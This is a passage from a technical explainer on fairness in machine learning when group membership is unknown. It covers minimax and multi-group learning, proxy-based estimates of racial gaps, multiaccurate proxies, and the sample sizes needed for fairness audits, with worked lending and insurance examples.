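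Minimax training is especially vulnerable to small groups because it concentrates on whichever group has the highest loss. Awasthi, Kale and Pensia (2024) show this in *Semi-supervised Group DRO* using linear regression on 20 features. In two large groups, the outcome depends on the same combination of features, but with opposite signs. A small third group follows one of the two patterns, and its features vary much more widely. If the third group has fewer than 20 labelled members, some model fits all of them perfectly but predicts the rest of the group very badly. Ignoring the third group also gives it a high loss. If its features vary ten times as much, the best compromise between the two large groups gives it a loss of 100, while a model that accounted for all three could keep every group's loss to about 3.3.

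Awasthi and colleagues train a model on each large group, find the one that does best on the small group, and use its predictions to label the small group's unlabelled members. In the example, this is nearly optimal with a single labelled member, since one label is enough to determine the sign. The method works only if some large group's best model also does well on the small group and the developer knows who belongs to which group.

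Minimax training can also compare groups by regret, as in the work on annotators' preferences. A group's regret is its loss minus the lowest loss that any available model could give it. Subtracting that lowest loss is useful when some groups are small, because small groups often have noisier labels.

### Near-best loss on every subgroup

*Multi-group learning* applies the idea of regret to a large class of subgroups. Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, formalised it. The developer chooses a class of subgroups and a benchmark class of models, and training has to find a predictor f such that, for every subgroup g above a minimum size,

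loss of f on g ≤ lowest loss of any benchmark model on g + ε

A subgroup that is merely hard to predict gets no extra attention, because its benchmark loss is high too. The condition also implies minimax fairness relative to the benchmark class. Each subgroup's best benchmark model does at least as well on that subgroup as the minimax model, so the largest subgroup loss of f is at most ε above the minimax value.

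For the lender who could only approve everyone or reject everyone, minimax training produced a coin flip for each applicant, with an error rate of 0.5 for both owners and renters. A multi-group learner is allowed to go outside the benchmark class, so it can combine the two models into "reject renters, approve owners", with error rates of 0.2 and 0.1.

*Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning* (Tosh and Hsu, 2021) gives an algorithm called PREPEND that builds such combinations. It starts with the model that has the lowest mean loss. If some benchmark model beats the current predictor on some subgroup by a set margin, PREPEND adds a rule to the front of the list, "if the person is in this subgroup, use this model", then checks again. Each new rule lowers the overall mean loss by at least the subgroup's share of the population times the margin, so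 the process must stop. If every subgroup has at least 10% of the people and the margin is 0.05, the list never has more than 200 rules.

The amount of data needed depends on the algorithm. Suppose there are a million benchmark models and 161,800 subgroups, the smallest with 10% of the data. Leaving out constant factors, PREPEND's guarantee for a subgroup with 10,000 members allows an excess loss of about 0.30. A more complicated algorithm by Tosh and Hsu, which outputs a randomised predictor, lowers this to about 0.05. That is nearly as good as training on the subgroup alone, with only an extra term that grows with the logarithm of the number of subgroups. The original algorithm of Rothblum and Yona needs far more data, because halving the allowed excess loss ε multiplies its requirement by about 256, compared with four for the best algorithm.

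The search takes as much computation as before. PREPEND has to find the pair of subgroup and model with the largest improvement, and for a huge class this again requires a heuristic or an exact solver.

A multi-group predictor is not guaranteed to exist for every loss. Rothblum and Yona show that, under mild conditions, it is guaranteed only if the best prediction for a person depends on that person's features and chance of a positive label, and not on the rest of the population. Error rates and squared error meet this condition, but the average of the false positive and false negative rates does not. In lending, for example, the best decision under that loss is to approve an applicant whose chance of repaying is above their group's average. An applicant with a 40% chance who belongs to one group that averages 20% and another that averages 60% should be approved based on the first group but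 rejected based on the second.

Multi-group learning also covers only subgroups defined by features, so it cannot help a group such as Q, whose members have the same records as everyone else but repay less often. It cannot extend to subgroups defined by outcome, because owners who repay and owners who default each have a benchmark model that is always right about them, and no predictor can match both. Rothblum and Yona also warn that a developer could deliberately weaken the guarantee by deleting the features that would define a group or by choosing benchmark models that all perform badly on it.

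### What no training method can guarantee

*No-Free-Fairness* measures disparity as the error rate outside a subgroup divided by the error rate inside it, or by a chosen floor if the inside rate is lower than that. For any training method and sample size, there is a noise-free population in which the expected ratio is at least ¼, the lower bound mentioned earlier.

The bound is less alarming than it looks, because equal error rates give a ratio of 1, which already satisfies it. The denominator can't exceed 1, so the ratio is at least the error rate outside the subgroup, and a standard argument shows that this rate can be ¼. Suppose the people outside the subgroup come in 2n equally common types, each with its own arbitrary label. A sample of n people leaves at least half the types unseen, and the method can only guess their labels, so it gets half of them wrong. The same argument works inside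 the subgroup, so a low loss is no easier to guarantee than a small disparity.

The paper also proves that if even the best model has an error rate of b on a subgroup, any model with equal error rates inside and outside that subgroup has an overall error rate of at least b. When the lender's data include home ownership, the best error rate for renters is 0.2, so equalizing error rates would raise the overall rate from 0.12 to at least 0.2. Minimax fairness avoids this increase because it does not require equal losses.

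## Training a proxy instead, and checking the result

A developer who worries mainly about one attribute, such as race, can use a proxy for it instead of protecting a large class of subgroups. Regulators already use proxies too. In 2013 the CFPB used Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, the surname-and-address method from the first section, to support a $98 million settlement with the car lender Ally Bank. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) report in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* that critics questioned whether guesses about race could justify such a penalty, and that insurance regulators in Colorado and New York are now considering tests that use similar proxies.

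### Why an accurate proxy can get the gap wrong

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two neighbourhoods of 100 loan applicants each. The lender slightly favours the disadvantaged group within each neighbourhood but approves far more people in the high-income neighbourhood.

| Neighbourhood | Advantaged group, approved | Disadvantaged group, approved | Everyone, approved |
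|---|---|---|---|
| High-income | 49 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 73 of 100 |
| Low-income | 6 of 30 | 21 of 70 | 27 of 100 |
| Both | 55 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 100 of 200 |

The true gap in approval rates is 10 points. An analyst who cannot see group membership might assign everyone to the larger group in their neighbourhood, which is right for 70% of people. The estimated gap is then 73% minus 27%, or 46 points, because the proxy counts 24 approvals as the advantaged group's when they went to members of the other group living in the same neighbourhood.

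Keeping the probabilities gives a better estimate. If everyone in the high-income neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of an advantaged person and 0.3 of a disadvantaged one, and the reverse holds in the low-income neighbourhood, the estimated gap falls to 18 points. Chen and colleagues prove that this weighted estimate is correct, given enough data, if decisions are unrelated to group membership among people with the same proxy variables. This condition holds when the proxy uses every feature the model uses, since people with identical features get identical decisions. A proxy that uses only surname and address leaves out income and repayment history, so the condition may not hold.

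Chen and colleagues tested both estimates on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, which include self-reported race. They predicted race from the applicant's census tract alone. Assigning people to groups overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while the weighted estimate understated them. Raising the confidence required to assign someone to a group from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the overstatement and left 63% of applicants without a group, up from 6.5%.

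Better predictions of race reduce these errors but do not remove them. Suppose an insurer charges white customers $1,000 on average and Black customers $1,200. A proxy labels 80% of customers white and is right about 95% of them. It labels the other 20% Black and is right about 75% of them. The proxy is right for 91% of customers overall, but those labeled white pay $1,010 on average and those labeled Black pay $1,150, so the measured gap is $140 instead of $200. Xin and colleagues prove that regressions on proxy race mix the groups' true effects in this way. In their data on North Carolina voters and car insurance, the proxy's mistakes also varied with the racial make-up and wealth of the ZIP code, so the estimated gap could be too large or too small.

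A proxy can also lead a developer to choose the less fair model. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*, predicted race from surnames on COMPAS and measured racial gaps in models' predictions. The gap measured with the proxy was 0.02, while the true gap was above 0.10. The proxy also made random forests appear fairer than decision trees, when the opposite was true.

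Their remedy uses three proxies, none of which has to be very accurate. For an attribute with two values, three proxies can give eight combinations of answers. The frequencies of these combinations provide seven independent numbers, which matches the number of unknowns (one group's share and two error rates for each proxy). If the proxies are better than guessing and make their mistakes independently within each group, the analyst can work out the error rates from the frequencies and correct the estimated gap without seeing anyone's true attribute. Zhu and colleagues report that proxies with only 68.85% accuracy were enough on COMPAS. Independence is a strong assumption, though. Xin and colleagues point out that relatives who share a surname often live near each other, so a surname proxy and an address proxy may make the same mistakes.

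### The range of possible gaps

Without such assumptions, the data usually do not determine the gap. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) considers an analyst with two data sets. One contains decisions and proxy variables, and the other, such as the census, contains proxy variables and group membership.

In the example with two neighbourhoods, the analyst knows that the lender approved 73 people in one and 27 in the other, and that the groups split 70 to 30 and 30 to 70. Between 43 and 70 of the 73 approvals went to the advantaged group, because 70 advantaged and 30 disadvantaged people live there. In the low-income neighbourhood, between 0 and 27 approvals went to the advantaged group. Its overall approval rate could be anywhere from 43% to 97%, with the other group's rate falling from 57% to 3% as it rises.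 The gap is between −14 and +94 points.

The range can also be narrow. If the lender approved everyone in the high-income neighbourhood and nobody in the other, the gap would have to be exactly 40 points. More informative proxies narrow the range. Kallus and colleagues argue that analysts should report the whole range, because any single estimate depends on assumptions they cannot test with the data.

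With more than two groups, a proxy may allow some gaps to be estimated much more precisely than others. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026) hid race in the Adult dataset and estimated income differences between four racial groups from predicted probabilities. For the combination of gaps that the proxy determined best, the estimate was 0.034 with a standard error of 0.017, and the true labels gave 0.028. The proxy carried only about a thirtieth as much information about the combination it determined worst.

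### Multiaccurate proxies

All the proxies so far measure a finished model. Training is harder because the model changes in response to the proxy, and a proxy that measures one model correctly may fail on the next. Diana and colleagues (2022) address this by dividing the work between two parties. An upstream party with records of the sensitive attribute trains a proxy, and downstream developers use that proxy to train their own models without receiving the attribute.

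The proxy gives each person a number ẑ, which does not have to be 0 or 1. For any model, the proxy's estimate of a group's error rate is

estimated error rate = (sum of ẑ over the people the model gets wrong) ÷ (sum of ẑ over everyone)

The proxy is good to within α if this estimate is within α of the group's true error rate for every model that a downstream developer might train. Each model has an *error region*, the set of people it gets wrong, and the proxy has to be right on average within each region, but not necessarily about each individual. Diana and colleagues call this *multiaccuracy*, after the condition in the work on multicalibration.

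In the earlier two-area population, a yes-or-no proxy that picks the likelier answer would label nobody a member. A proxy that gives each resident their area's share of members, 0.3 in A and 0.05 in B, correctly estimates the group's error rate at 20%.

The same proxy fails for the lender that approves everyone, where it still gives 20% although the group's true error rate is 47%. The probability of membership is guaranteed to be a perfect proxy only when attribute and label are independent given the features, and here they are not. Any proxy that uses only the area can give an estimate of at most 30%, so the upstream party would need more features.

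Diana and colleagues build the proxy by minimising the squared error in predicting the attribute, subject to the condition on error regions. Training is again a game. An auditor looks for the model whose error region the proxy gets most wrong, and the learner then adjusts the proxy. The upstream party needs the labels for the downstream tasks, or at least a family of rules that could have generated them.

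If the proxy is good to within α, a developer who equalises the estimated error rates also equalises the true ones to within 2α. Diana and colleagues study this parity, but the definition also covers minimax training. The model with the lowest estimated worst-group error has a true worst-group error at most 2α above the best possible, because the estimates for that model and for the best one can each be off by at most α.

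The main experiment used census records of 101,270 people in New York State. The task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, without using race, sex or age. Diana and colleagues trained linear classifiers under limits on the difference in error rates between two groups, and compared the multiaccurate proxy with the true attribute and with simpler proxies:

- For race (white or non-white), the multiaccurate proxy gave a gap about 0.3 points larger and an error rate about 1 point higher than the true attribute did. A yes-or-no proxy from logistic regression cost more than another point of accuracy.
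- For age (above or below 40), the results with the proxy and the true attribute were nearly identical. Closing the gap from about 5 points to almost zero raised the overall error rate from about 25% to just under 29%. The simpler proxies could not bring the gap below about 1 point.
- For sex, the smallest gap was about 0.7 points larger with the multiaccurate proxy than with the true attribute.

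These results are good, and they carried over to new people, but race was an easy test because the gap in error rates started at only about 2.5 points. Ordinary linear regression, without the condition on error regions, was only about 0.2 points less accurate than the multiaccurate proxy for race, so much of the gain seems to come from using numbers instead of yes-or-no labels. On some other tasks the proxy failed, and the downstream models broke their fairness limits. The upstream party could see every such failure while training the proxy.

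### Training with a few recorded attributes

A developer may know the attribute for a small part of their data, for example because some customers volunteered it. Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji (2023), in *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime*, trained a neural network to predict the attribute from the 20% of records that included it. They then trained a classifier on the other 80% with a limit on unfairness between the predicted groups. The method they propose applies the limit only to people whose group the network predicts confidently. The table gives accuracy and the gap in selection rates between the two real groups, averaged over seven runs.

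| Training method | Adult, accuracy | Adult, selection gap | COMPAS, accuracy | COMPAS, selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 85.1% | 17.1 points | 68.1% | 28.5 points |
| Parity limit, true attribute | 82.9% | 0.5 | 63.4% | 3.2 |
| Parity limit, predicted attribute | 82.9% | 0.9 | 63.4% | 4.9 |
| Parity limit, confident predictions only | 83.0% | 0.7 | 67.6% | 8.5 |
| Adversarially reweighted learning | 85.0% | 17.3 | 67.2% | 29.0 |
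| Chi-square method | 82.3% | 18.4 | 67.2% | 28.2 |

The predicted attribute did almost as well as the true one on Adult and slightly worse on COMPAS. Kenfack and colleagues report that their findings hold when only 5% of records include the attribute.

The selection gap was about the same under the two minimax methods as under average-loss training, as expected, since the minimax methods do not aim for equal selection rates. The comparison does not show whether the proxies or the minimax methods would be more accurate for the worst-off group.

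Kenfack and colleagues also argue that models are less unfair when the attribute is hard to predict. On LSAC, the data set on law students, their network predicted the attribute with 55% accuracy, and the selection gap was 1.4 points. But on COMPAS, where accuracy was a middling 72%, the gap was the largest of all five data sets. A model can still be unfair when the attribute is hard to predict, if the few features that do reveal it also strongly influence the decisions.

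### Choosing between the approaches

| | Protecting a large subgroup class | Training a proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute data needed for training | None | A sample with the attribute, or outside data such as the census |
| Who is protected | Every subgroup in the class | Groups defined by the chosen attribute |
| Main search | For the worst subgroup, repeated for each new model | For the error region the proxy gets most wrong, done once for many models |
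| Estimate of each person's attribute | None | Yes, usually a probability |
| Typical failure | Protects a subgroup nobody cares about | Misjudges the real group |

If even a modest sample with the attribute is available, there is a stronger case for using a proxy for that attribute than for minimax over many subgroups. The developer can measure how well the proxy matches the real group, whereas a developer using a large subgroup class can only hope that some subgroup does. The proxy also avoids guarding against subsets of people that no real group resembles, which is where minimax methods lost the most accuracy. But it helps only with the attribute it was trained to predict. A proxy for race does nothing for disabled applicants, and protecting Black women requires a proxy for that combination.

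The computing requirements are hard to compare in general. Diana and colleagues, like the subgroup auditors, need ordinary learning routines that always find the best rule, and in practice both use heuristics. But the upstream party does most of the computation once, and many developers can then use the same proxy.

Privacy is a reason to prefer the subgroup class to a proxy. Barrainkua and colleagues object on ethical and legal grounds to building a classifier whose purpose is to predict a person's sensitive information. This objection is weaker against the multiaccurate proxy, which can work even when it predicts individuals poorly, and against the deliberately weak proxies of Zhu and colleagues. Neither kind of proxy would satisfy someone who objects to any guess about their race, however vague.

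### Whether the adversary is itself a proxy

The adversary in adversarially reweighted learning also gives each person a number, their weight. If it gives high weights to people in area A, where group members are three times as common as in the whole population, the weight is an unintended proxy for membership.

The adversary still differs from a trained proxy in its source of information. It computes its numbers from the developer's own records, so they contain no information about race beyond what is in those records. A surname proxy adds outside knowledge about which surnames are common in which groups. The adversary also searches for high loss, which need not correlate with race. The earlier test of how well a linear model predicts race and sex does not show what the adversary had learned, because Lahoti and colleagues trained that model on recorded race and sex.

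A classifier that never sees the sensitive attribute when making decisions may still have to act on an implicit guess about it. *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (Hou and Zhang, 2024) studies classifiers that use recorded attributes only in training. Suppose the goal is to approve equal shares of the people in each group who would repay a loan. Approving an applicant changes the gap between these shares by an amount that depends on how much more common the applicant's features are among one group's repayers than the other's. The sign of this difference amounts to the best guess of the applicant's group, and its size reflects how confident the guess is. So if limiting the gap requires changing decisions, the most accurate way to do so is to adjust them according to features that predict the group.

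### How many people an audit needs

Checking whether a real group gained requires some record of who belongs to it, whichever approach the developer used. Lahoti and colleagues name this as a limitation of their method and others like it. A falling maximum loss doesn't show that the group gained, because the real group's error can rise at the same time.

The sample can be small compared with the training data. By the usual normal approximation, the number of group members needed to measure an error rate with 95% confidence is

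members = 1.96² × 0.25 ÷ margin²

For a margin of 5 percentage points, this gives about 384 members. The 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome at an error rate of 50%, which is the worst case. At an error rate of 20%, about 246 members are enough. If the group is 10% of the population, a random sample needs about 3,840 people to include 384 members. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds without the approximation, requires a larger sample. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) uses it to set a sample of 184 for a 10-point margin, where the approximation gives 96.

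Measuring a gap between two groups to within 5 percentage points takes about 768 people from each group. Adding people from the larger group cannot make up for a shortage in the smaller one, so *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) measures the size of an audit by the minimum number required from each group.

Asking people only where the group is common requires a smaller sample but can bias the estimated error rate. In area A, asking 1,280 people would be enough to find 384 members, but the audit would yield that area's error rate of 30%, when the group's true rate is 20%. The developer has to sample both areas and weight the results.

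Showing that the group gained from minimax training is harder still, because the gains are often small. Suppose the developer tests the old and new models on the same 384 members, and exactly one of the models is right for 10% of them. The margin of error on the change is then about 3 points. Reducing it to 1 point takes about 3,840 members, or 38,400 people if the group is 10% of the population. The developer also needs to know the true outcomes. When only some are known, *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (Gao and Gronsbell, 2025) offers a method that predicts the missing ones. In two medical audits, it cut the variance of the estimates by about half, which is about the same effect as doubling the labelled sample. The method does not supply missing group membership.

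Published audits often rely on much less data. In *Same Model, Different People* (2026), one comparison by race of how often a model correctly predicted hospital readmission used 43 readmissions from 38 patients in one group and 31 from 24 patients in another. The margins of error on those two rates could be as wide as 15 and 18 percentage points. Running the same models with different numerical settings on the computer changed 6 of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts that sampling error left unsettled, but none of the 43 settled ones.

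Formal bounds on a group's error also need attribute data. Barrainkua and colleagues can compute the highest and lowest error a group could have across the distributions in SPECTRE's uncertainty set, but only if part of the data records who belongs to the group. Their bound on the overall error doesn't need group labels. Both kinds of bound hold only if the true distribution lies in the set.

However, an incomplete record may be enough to choose a training method. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) simulated audits that picked the best of five training methods on US census data, and hid some or all of the race and sex labels from training. Hiding labels changed the recommended method in 37.3% of comparisons. Rerunning the audit with all the labels but a different random seed, which also changed the sample, changed the recommendation in 53.8%.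 With no labels, several of the methods became identical to average-loss training. Tomar used all the true labels for evaluation, so the study does not show that an auditor can do without them.

In the same study, when two runs of average-loss training differed only in their seed, the worst-served combination of race and sex differed in 58.4% of comparisons. An audit that picks out the worst group after seeing the results may therefore be reporting chance variation, which is a reason to decide beforehand which groups to check.
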